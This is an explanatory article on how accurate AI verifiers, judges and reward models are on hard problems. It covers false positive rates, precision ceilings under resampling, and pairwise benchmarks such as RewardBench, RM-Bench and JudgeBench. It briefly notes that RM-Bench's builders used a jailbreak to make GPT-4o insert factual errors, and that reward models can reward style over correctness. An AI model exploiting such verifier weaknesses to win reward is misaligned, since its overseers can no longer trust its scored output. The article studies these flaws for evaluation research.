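# How accurate are AI verifiers and reward models as problems get harder, and how should that be measured?

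## What is a verifier, and what errors can it make?

A verifier is any procedure that judges whether an AI system's answer to a problem is right without having the correct answer at hand. The model that writes the answers is the generator, and each answer it writes is a candidate. A language model's output is partly random, so running a generator twenty times on one problem will usually produce several different candidates, some right and some wrong. Developers can therefore improve results without retraining the model by sampling many candidates and using a verifier to choose which one to submit. Researchers call this test-time scaling because the extra computation happens while the model is in use. Verifiers are also used in training, where reinforcement learning rewards a model for the candidates that a verifier accepts.

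Accuracy depends a lot on how an answer is chosen from a model's samples. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With enough samples, the model produces at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems, but submitting its most common answer gets only about 43% of them right. So for more than half of the problems, the samples included a correct answer but the most common answer was wrong.

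### Kinds of verifier

The usual verifier for a computer program is a set of unit tests, which run the program on a few fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. One task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reproduces a solution by the model CodeGen-6B that also rounds every number down to an integer. The program passes HumanEval's own tests for this task because they contain only integers. It fails the extended test suite, HumanEval+, which adds decimals. Formal mathematics has a better verifier, the proof checker, which is a program that accepts a proof only if the proof is valid. Stroebl and colleagues call this an oracle verifier and note that most domains have none.

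A scalar reward model is a neural network that reads a problem and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for better answers. Developers train these models on people's preferences between answers or on answers labeled right or wrong. Skywork-Reward, which comes in 8 and 27 billion parameter versions, is a general-purpose example. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes it among the verifiers that choose between answers to bar exam questions. Skywork-Reward is an outcome reward model because it scores the answer as a whole. To turn its score into a verdict, someone has to set a threshold above which answers are accepted.

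A judge is a general language model prompted to check an answer, and it needs no special training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) print their full prompt in *Variation in Verification*. They instruct the model to act as an impartial judge, look for mistakes, and disregard length and style, then explain its thinking and finish with one of two labels, correct or incorrect. They gave this prompt to 15 models, from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, and also used each model as a generator.

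A process reward model scores every step of a solution and then combines the scores. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) illustrates why this is useful with a solution that goes wrong at its second step but still reaches the correct final answer. Checking only the final answer would pass this solution, while a good process reward model should give the second step a low score. According to *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (2025), DeepMind researchers introduced the idea in 2022, and OpenAI followed in 2023 with a model trained on PRM800K, a large collection of human judgments of individual steps. Because human labels for steps are expensive, developers commonly use a shortcut described by V, Rathee and Anand (2025) in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. A model finishes the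 solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right final answer. This rule could easily label the faulty second step in the earlier example as correct.

Finally, a generative verifier is a model trained to write out its check before giving a verdict. In the version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, the training data were written critiques of candidate solutions, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the words of a favourable verdict. Such a model can redo a calculation in writing before giving its verdict, which a reward model that outputs only a number cannot do. Generative verifiers are not sharply distinct from judges. Zhou and colleagues count their prompted models as generative verifiers because these also reason in writing first, so the practical difference is the training. V and colleagues report that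 prompting alone often gives worse results on reasoning benchmarks than training a model to verify.

Not all researchers call all of these verifiers. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, from ranking, which picks the best of several, and they count most reward models as ranking. Iyengar and V and colleagues use "verifier" for both. The wider use is convenient because a threshold can turn any score into a decision to accept or reject.

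### From many candidates to one answer

The share of a generator's sampled answers to a problem that are correct is its pass rate, p. If the samples are independent, each one fails with probability 1 − p, and all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one is correct is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

A generator with a pass rate of 5% has a 64% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 20 samples, and a 99.4% chance in 100. This chance is called coverage. No method of choosing among the samples can be right more often than that, because a verifier can only pick a correct answer if the generator has produced one.

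The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average pass rate in it gives coverage estimates that are far too high. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that pass rate, ten samples would give 96% coverage. Iyengar used each problem's own pass rate and got 61%. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and extra samples help little on those.

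Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a score. The system samples n candidates, scores each, and submits the one with the highest score. It always submits something, and only the order of the scores matters.

Rejection sampling uses a verdict instead. The system samples candidates one at a time until the verifier accepts one, then submits it. If the sampling budget runs out first, it submits nothing. A related method filters a large batch at once. AlphaCode, the DeepMind system described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), generated a very large number of programs for each competition problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten.

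### Counting the errors

Suppose a generator with a 20% pass rate on a problem writes 1,000 candidate solutions, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Answer is wrong | 80 (false positives) | 720 (true negatives) | 800 |
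| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Each row shows how the verifier treats one kind of answer. It accepts 160 of the 200 correct answers, so its true positive rate, or recall, is 80%. It accepts 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so its false positive rate is 10% and its true negative rate is 90%. Some papers use other terms. In their theoretical model, Stroebl and colleagues call the true positive rate "completeness" and the true negative rate "soundness". For programs by Llama 3.1 8B, they set the completeness of HumanEval's tests at 1 and the soundness at 0.75, which means that the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) uses "false acceptances" and "false rejections", which are probably the clearest terms.

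The "accepts" column contains 240 answers, of which 160 are correct and 80 are wrong. Precision is therefore 67%, and the false discovery rate is 33%. Without the verifier, a randomly chosen candidate would be correct only 20% of the time. The difference between precision and this baseline, 47 percentage points, is the verifier gain. Unlike the rates along the rows, precision also depends on the share of candidates that are correct, so it can fall on hard problems even if those rates stay the same.

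Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, here 85%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 88%. A useless verifier that rejects everything would score 80% on plain accuracy for these candidates, but 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as coin-flipping.

For a verifier that gives scores, all these figures depend on the threshold for accepting an answer. A stricter threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. The ROC curve plots this trade-off.

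How much each kind of error matters depends on how many answers the generator can sample. Stroebl and colleagues regard false rejections as the lesser problem, because the generator can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct answer, while more sampling can't reveal that an accepted answer is wrong. This reasoning holds when many samples are available, but not when there is only one. Iyengar studied a coding agent that solved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, with one attempt at each. Submitting only the attempts that a language-model verifier scored at 0.5 or higher lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent couldn't try again.

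### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Papers on verifiers use "false positive rate" for two different quantities. One is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which in the table above is 80 out of 800, or 10%. The other is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 80 out of 240, or 33%.

The AlphaCode paper calculates its false positive rates as a share of accepted answers. Its developers examined by hand one passing program for each of 50 problems that one of their models had solved according to the tests. They reported false positive rates of 60% for APPS, another programming benchmark, and 30% for HumanEval. For their own dataset, CodeContests, the rate was 62% before they generated extra tests and dropped poorly tested problems, and 4% afterwards. Every program they examined had passed, so these are false discovery rates, which don't measure what share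 of wrong programs the tests catch.

The confusion can even reverse a finding. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that pass the basic tests of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark, a larger share are wrong when the generator is weak. Iyengar reanalyzed the same released samples and found that the false positive rate on HumanEval rises with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, and Stroebl and colleagues do report in their abstract a strong correlation between a model's accuracy and its false positive rate, without giving the direction. But the two trends are opposite, because Iyengar divides the number of wrong programs that pass by the number of all wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues divide it by the number of all passing programs.

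Tests can accept a larger share of a strong generator's wrong programs than of a weak one's, even though a smaller share of the strong generator's accepted programs are wrong. Suppose two generators each write 1,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct one. The weak generator gets 50 right, and the tests accept 2% of its 950 wrong programs, which is 19. Of its 69 accepted programs, 28% are wrong. The strong generator gets 900 right, and its mistakes are subtle enough that the tests accept 30 of its 100 wrong programs, or 30%. Of its 930 accepted programs, only 3% are wrong.

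From here on, "false positive rate" means the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. This is the textbook definition, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses it too. "False discovery rate" means the share of accepted answers that are wrong, even where a cited paper calls it something else.

### What counts as a hard problem

Difficulty, in most of this research, means how rarely generators solve a problem, and the measure is the pass rate: the lower the pass rate, the harder the problem. The question is whose pass rate. Snell and colleagues, in an influential study of test-time scaling, measured difficulty for a single generator. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled 64 answers per problem from each of their 15 models and averaged the 15 pass rates. (They call the result a difficulty score, although a high score means an easy problem.)

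A model's own pass rate is the right measure of difficulty for deciding how many samples to draw from it. The average pass rate across models is more useful for comparing a verifier's performance on answers from many generators, because it sorts the problems the same way for every generator. But the average can hide large differences between models. An average of 50% could mean that every model solves the problem half the time, or that half of the models always solve it and the rest never do, in which case no verifier could help the models that never solve it.

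Models tend to struggle with the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the pass rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH, and both models failed more than 95% of the time on 38 of the 128 problems. Despite this close agreement, a problem could still be hard for one model and manageable for another.

Bae adds that difficulty also depends on the number of attempts, and treats a set of problems as hard when the pass rate multiplied by the number of attempts is small. A problem with a 1% pass rate is hard with five attempts, where coverage is 5%, but not with 500, where it is 99%.

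Very low pass rates are also difficult to measure. A generator with a true pass rate of 1% on a problem will fail all 64 of its samples about 53% of the time. So when a dataset has problems with no correct samples, they probably include some that the generator cannot solve and others that it would have solved with a few hundred more tries.

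## Why do hard problems need a more accurate verifier?

A verifier can become almost useless on hard problems even if its error rates stay the same. It accepts a fixed share of the wrong answers, and on a hard problem nearly all the answers are wrong, so the wrong answers it accepts can outnumber the correct ones. The same thing happens in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false even when the test is good.

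### Precision at different pass rates

Call the verifier's true positive rate t and its false positive rate f. A random candidate is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t, so a candidate is both correct and accepted with probability tp. In the same way, it is both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). This gives a formula for precision:

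precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

A hypothetical verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows the results if it judges 10,000 candidate answers for each of four problems.

| Pass rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | under 1% |

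In the last three rows, the number of wrong answers accepted barely changes because almost every candidate is already wrong, but the number of correct answers accepted falls tenfold with each row.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 9 for this verifier. At a pass rate of 50%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1. At a pass rate of 1%, they rise from 1:99 to 9:99, so the verifier still accepts eleven wrong answers for every correct one.

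Real judges can be much weaker than this. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. On average a judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so t/f is only about 1.8. With those rates, precision would be 65% on a problem with a 50% pass rate and less than 2% on a problem with a 1% pass rate. (These are averages over the whole benchmark, and the judges' rates on its hardest problems could be different.)

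Pass rates this low do occur. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, found problems where 1% or fewer of the samples were correct. Success can be rarer still in research mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five AI models 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. A formal check confirmed every solution. If Astra had instead claimed to solve all 68 problems, and a verifier with a 10% false positive rate had judged its solutions, the verifier would have accepted six or seven wrong solutions along with the two right ones.

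### How low must the false positive rate be?

The precision formula can be turned around to find the false positive rate that a given precision requires. If P is the precision wanted, then

f = tp(1 − P) / (P(1 − p)).

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions, then for 90% of the solutions it accepts to be correct, its false positive rate can be at most 10% on a problem with a 50% pass rate, 1.1% at a pass rate of 10%, 0.1% at 1%, and 0.01% at 0.1%. On hard problems, the false positive rate therefore can't exceed about a tenth of the pass rate. When the pass rate falls tenfold, the false positive rate must also fall about tenfold to maintain the same precision.

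Accepting more of the correct answers barely improves precision. At a 1% pass rate, increasing the true positive rate from 90% to 100% raises precision from 8.3% to 9.2%. It's usually better to lower the false positive rate, even if the verifier then rejects more correct answers. At the same pass rate, a strict verifier that accepts only 45% of correct answers but 0.1% of wrong ones has a precision of 82%. However, the generator then needs about twice as many samples before the verifier accepts a correct one.

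*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an open-source system for checking mathematical solutions. Its stated goal is to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while keeping the share of correct solutions it rejects below a small limit. One reason for this goal is that some AI systems for mathematics store the lemmas (intermediate results) that their verifier accepts and build later work on them. If the verifier is weak, false lemmas accumulate and ruin the run.

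*NOVA* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI system that keeps and learns from the results its verifier accepts, so one false acceptance can make similar errors more likely later. It concludes that the system has to devote more resources to verification as it gets closer to the frontier of what it can discover. This result is theoretical, but it fits the arithmetic above.

### The precision ceiling

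One might hope to make up for a mediocre verifier by drawing more samples. Iyengar gives an exact formula for how far this can go. If a system draws up to N samples on one problem and submits one that the verifier accepts, the probability that it submits a correct answer is

S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = tp and s = a + f(1 − p).

Here a is the probability that a single sample is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted, whether or not it is correct. The first factor, a/s, is the verifier's precision on this problem. The second factor, 1 − (1 − s)^N, is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the N samples.

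For rejection sampling, the formula follows from summing a geometric series. The system submits a correct answer on attempt k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 samples and the next one is both correct and accepted, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Summing this over attempts 1 to N gives S. Iyengar's proof covers a system that draws all N samples at once and picks randomly among the accepted ones. The result is the same, because taking the first accepted sample in a random order is equivalent to picking an accepted sample at random.

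As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, but the first doesn't depend on N. Success therefore approaches a/s, the precision ceiling, and cannot exceed it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) states the same limit and uses it to justify verifier gain as a measure of how much resampling could help.

For a problem with a 1% pass rate, the verifier from the first table has a = 0.009 and s = 0.108, so the ceiling is 8.3%. The table below compares coverage, which is the success rate of a perfect verifier, with the success rates of this verifier and one with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

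| Samples | Coverage | Success, f = 10% | Success, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 18% | 7.5% | 16% |
| 100 | 63% | 8.3% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 8.3% | 90% |

With 100 samples, the generator has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, but the system submits a correct answer only about 8% of the time. The weaker verifier almost always accepts an answer within 100 samples, and that answer is wrong eleven times out of twelve. Going from 20 samples to 100 raises the chance of generating a correct answer by 45 percentage points, but raises the chance of submitting one by less than one point.

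The two verifiers look identical at one sample and similar at ten. Iyengar proves that false acceptances can reduce success by at most the false positive rate times the number of samples. With ten samples and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss is therefore at most one percentage point. Such a verifier could easily look perfect in a small trial, and its ceiling would only show after hundreds of samples.

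Best-of-n has a different ceiling. As n grows, its accuracy depends on the precision among the candidates with the very highest scores. This could be higher than the average precision of accepted answers if the top scores go mostly to correct answers, or lower if a few wrong answers get extremely high scores. Iyengar treats which of these happens as an empirical question.

The ceiling for a whole benchmark is the average of the ceilings on its individual problems, which can be far below the verifier's overall precision. Suppose half of the problems have a 50% pass rate and half have a 1% pass rate. If the verifier from the first table judges one answer to each problem, about 75% of the answers it accepts will be correct, because most of them come from the easy half. But if the system resamples every problem until the verifier accepts an answer, it will be right on 90% of the easy problems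 and 8% of the hard ones, an average of 49%. This is lower because resampling makes the system submit answers to hard problems that it would otherwise have left blank.

### Why later acceptances are less trustworthy

Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 that this matters for real programs. They used HumanEval's unit tests as the verifier and the larger HumanEval+ test suite as the standard for correctness. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model, and 1,000 per task from Cohere's Command Light, a weak model that often wrote no passing program.

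Several weak models would be less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o is with one. These models can't catch up by resampling, however cheap their samples are.

In their second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong submissions. A simulated system drew programs for each task until one passed the tests or it had made K attempts, with K up to 200. It gained one point for submitting a correct program and lost a fixed number of points, between zero and eight, for submitting a wrong one. If nothing passed, it scored zero. They repeated this 1,000 times, shuffling the samples each time. Computation carried no penalty, so the only possible reason to stop early was the risk of submitting a wrong program.

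They found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. This happens because the mix of tasks changes. Most HumanEval tasks are either quite easy or quite hard for a given model. The easy ones get a passing program within the first few attempts and drop out, so the later attempts are nearly all on hard tasks, where precision is low. The samples are independent, so on any single task, a program accepted on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first.

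Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this process with a simple theoretical model whose numbers are based on Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a pass rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a pass rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones, whether the task is easy or hard. These rates give the following results for 1,000 tasks.

| Attempt | Tasks remaining | Share of these that are hard | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | False discovery rate |
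|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 42% | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| 2 | 331 | 83% | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| 3 | 184 | 97% | 28 | 39 | 58% |

By the third attempt, the tests are accepting more wrong programs than correct ones, although their error rates have not changed at all.

Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, another attempt is worthwhile only when the false discovery rate on that attempt is below 1/(1 + c). For a penalty of four points, the limit is 20%. In the simple model, the first attempt is under this limit and the second is far over it, so the system should try once and then stop. With the real programs, the best number of attempts at this penalty was at most five for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues compared. When the penalty was high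 enough, the best number was zero.

These small numbers result from the penalty for wrong answers. When wrong answers are penalized no more than blank ones, extra attempts never reduce the expected score, and S in Iyengar's formula never falls as N grows. The experiment therefore shows that a user who would rather have no program than a buggy one should stop resampling early, not that resampling makes a system less accurate.

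The false discovery rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, which could therefore usefully make many more attempts when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Test quality also mattered. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in one of their analyses, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct, and these tasks accounted for much of the gap between weak and strong models. The real results therefore probably reflect both rarer correct answers and worse tests on some tasks, while the simple model includes only the first.

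In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in mathematics. The model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference answer. The program isn't a verifier in the sense used here, because it was given the correct answer, but it can still accept a solution that reaches that answer through bad reasoning. Three mathematicians with PhDs graded 300 accepted solutions without knowing how many attempts each problem had taken. They judged 28% to be wrong when the first accepted solution came within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight.

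Each group had only 100 solutions, so the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% probably isn't. Two language-model judges graded 1,000 solutions from each group and found the same upward trend, but they marked far fewer solutions wrong. The stricter judge marked 24% of the last group wrong, about half the mathematicians' figure.

Rao and colleagues derive the same precision formula and use it to explain their result. If a model needed many attempts to get one solution accepted, its pass rate is probably low, so the accepted solution is more likely to be a false positive. For simplicity, they assume that the false positive rate is the same on every problem, but they acknowledge that it probably depends on difficulty. Their data can't show how much of the rise comes from low pass rates and how much from changes in the false positive rate.

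Verifier accuracy also matters for training. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. With two samples per problem, they got 5,246 pairs, and the trained model averaged 21.7% on five mathematics benchmarks. With 16 samples, they got 16,241 pairs, but the average was slightly lower, at 20.7%. They blame lucky guesses among the extra solutions. They also argue that learning from very rare solutions can destabilize training even if the solutions are correct, so false acceptances may not fully explain the result.

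### When the ceiling doesn't apply

The ceiling disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. With f = 0, precision is 100% at every pass rate, and the success formula becomes 1 − (1 − tp)^N, which approaches 100% as N grows, as long as t and p are both above zero. This makes formal proof attractive for very hard problems. Even a proof checker that rejected half of all correct proofs would only roughly double the number of samples needed.

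But a proof checker only guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement. If the translation is wrong, a system with a perfect proof checker can still give a wrong answer to the original problem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) examines such errors in Lean, a widely used proof checker. Two language-model judges reviewed 225 formal statements that earlier checks had flagged as suspicious, and both called 187 of them unfaithful to the original problem. Because these statements were already under suspicion, the result is weak evidence of how common bad translations are.

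For an imperfect verifier, the formula needs the false positive rate on the particular problem, because an average over many problems can be very misleading. For example, two verifiers might both accept 90% of correct answers and, on average, 10% of wrong ones. The first accepts 10% of wrong answers on every problem, while the second accepts all wrong answers on one problem in ten and none on the rest. With a 1% pass rate and 100 samples per problem, the first leads to a correct submission 8% of the time and the second 54%. Real unit tests can behave more like the second verifier. Iyengar ran more than 80,000 programs for CodeContests problems and found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but a large share of them on a few.

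The formula also assumes that samples on the same problem are independent, which isn't true of an agent that reads its failed attempts before trying again. Iyengar warns that the formula doesn't model duplicate or nearly duplicate answers, which could bias its predictions when N is large. If a generator keeps writing the same wrong answer and the verifier keeps rejecting it, 100 samples offer far fewer than 100 chances for a false acceptance, and the system may do better than the formula predicts. But if the generator's correct solutions all take the same form and the verifier rejects that form, more sampling won't help. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier might reject every correct solution to a problem, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

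## What do pairwise tests of judges and reward models measure?

The best-known benchmarks for reward models and judges measure pairwise accuracy, which is how often a verifier prefers the better of two answers to the same prompt. They don't measure false positive rates, so a verifier can score very well on them and still accept far too many wrong answers to hard problems.

### How a pairwise test works

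Each test item has a prompt, a better answer (usually called "chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). A reward model scores each answer separately, and its accuracy is the share of items where the chosen answer gets the higher score. Random scoring would be 50% accurate.

A pairwise test counts only which answer scores higher, not by how much. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model based on Llama 3 gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly described the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement". The reward model would get full credit for this pair. But it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, so it would get no credit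 if that version were paired with the correct answer.

Judges usually read both answers in one prompt and name the better one. This can cause position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that most of the specialized judge models in its comparison had this bias.

To control for the order of the answers, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows the judge every pair in both orders. The judge gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as errors. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, and a judge that flips a coin each time scores 25%, because it has to be right twice. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a judge prefers wrong answers. PandaLM, a small model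 trained as a judge, scored 13%, which could mean that it contradicted itself or declared ties on most pairs.

Other papers use more lenient scoring. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also uses both orders, but averages the two outputs and gives half a point for a tie, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) shows each pair in only one order and swaps the answers in some pairs at random. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 58% of JudgeBench right in that test and 41% in the original one. The prompts also differed, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

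Reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't affect them. This gives them a small advantage over judges under the strict rule. When a reward model can't distinguish two answers, its scores will still usually differ slightly, and it will rank about half of those pairs correctly by chance. A judge that guesses separately in each order will get only a quarter right, because it must be correct in both orders.

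### RewardBench and its successor

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. It has four sections, and most of its material comes from existing datasets.

| Section | Prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
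| Hard chat | 456 | Follows the instruction | Looks good but often answers a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous | Complies with the dangerous request, or refuses the harmless one |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Reference solution to a math problem, or correct code | Wrong solution by a model, or code with a bug |

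The reasoning section has 447 math pairs and 984 code pairs, the latter from 164 exercises in each of six programming languages. Lambert and colleagues weight math and code equally. Their overall score also includes several older sets of human preferences, at half the weight of the other sections.

The best open model in the original paper scored 89.0% overall, with 97% on both chat and reasoning but only 77% on hard chat. By October 2026, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compared judges on public benchmarks, reported 97.6% for the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-8B. With scores this high, the benchmark can hardly distinguish between the best models.

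There are several likely reasons for this. Many of the pairs were easy from the start. One subset compares answers by GPT-4 Turbo with answers by Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and another compares answers rated 10 out of 10 with answers rated 1. Liu and colleagues point out that when the better answer comes from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, a reward model can pick the better answer by recognizing the strong model's style. The math pairs have a similar weakness because people wrote the correct solutions and a model wrote the wrong ones.

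Reward models may also have been trained on some of the test material. Tan and colleagues suspect this for the reasoning section, because its math pairs come from PRM800K, which many developers use to train reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on the old and new benchmarks correlated less closely for existing models than for models they had trained themselves. They see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark.

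RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with many correct answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct answer highest, which lowers the chance level to 25%. For the math questions, Malik and colleagues found candidate correct answers by majority vote among model answers, then checked every item by hand.

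The questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", are scored differently. A reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap in scores between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. This is stricter than an ordinary pairwise test because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

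Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The highest overall score in the original RewardBench 2 paper was 84.1%, from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B. That model's weakest area was precise instructions, at 66%. It scored 78% on math, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that came fifth overall, scored 90%. Someone who chooses a math verifier by overall score could therefore choose badly.

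Part of the drop comes from the four-answer format. *CLM-as-a-Judge* includes results for RewardBench 2 both in its normal form and split into pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B picked the correct answer in 95.0% of the pairs but ranked it first out of four only 87.6% of the time. If the correct answer had an independent 5% chance of losing to each of the three wrong ones, it would rank first 86% of the time, close to the actual result. For this model, the new questions lowered accuracy by less than three points compared with RewardBench, and the extra wrong answers lowered it by another seven. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns against comparing its four-answer scores with pairwise ones.

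### Separating style from substance

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to keep reward models from scoring well by favoring style. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer for most of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts, but an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers to dangerous requests. In the chat section, they used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For math and code, they sampled several solutions to each problem and kept one correct and one incorrect.

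They then had GPT-4o produce three versions of each answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one make nine possible pairs for each prompt, which they divide into three groups:

- In "easy" pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- In "normal" pairs, both answers have the same style.
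- In "hard" pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

In the chat section, correct answers average 40 tokens (roughly, word fragments) in the concise style and 423 in the formatted style.

On the hard pairs, leading reward models of 2024 such as Skywork-Reward got 46.6% right, slightly worse than chance. Style still affects some recent judges, though less. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested its own judge, JEV, on all nine pairings for 500 prompts, in both orders. JEV's accuracy was 8.8 percentage points lower on hard pairs than on normal ones.

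### Two answers from the same model

JudgeBench most closely matches the task of a verifier choosing among one generator's samples. Tan and colleagues reasoned that if a model can't answer a question reliably, it will also struggle to tell its own correct answers from its wrong ones. They took questions with known answers from three difficult datasets: college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, reasoning and math problems from LiveBench, and programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

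For each question, Tan and colleagues sampled several answers from one model and graded them automatically. They discarded questions where the answers were all correct or all wrong, and built pairs from the rest. They also had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers and removed any on which it disagreed with the automatic grader, to avoid counting answers as wrong only because of their formatting. The benchmark has 620 pairs, 350 with answers by GPT-4o and 270 with answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

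The original results were poor. GPT-4o got 50.9% of its own pairs right with a simple prompt, and 56.6% with a longer prompt with instructions to solve the problem before judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64.3% on the same pairs, and five reward models scored between 59% and 64%. Four of those reward models got exactly half of the 42 coding pairs right.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by almost 20 points, to 44.8%, on pairs of its own answers. The difficulty of those pairs probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because GPT-4o's accuracy was only about three points lower on them than on pairs of GPT-4o's answers. This fits the idea that a model finds its own mistakes especially hard to recognize.

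These results are now mainly of historical interest. A 2025 revision of the paper added o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It got 80.9% of the GPT-4o pairs right at its highest reasoning setting and 70.6% at its lowest. At the highest setting, it got all 42 coding pairs right but only 68% of the knowledge pairs. Reward models have also improved. The table compares the scores of the leading reward model in each benchmark's original paper with the 2026 scores for Skywork-Reward-V2-8B in *CLM-as-a-Judge*.

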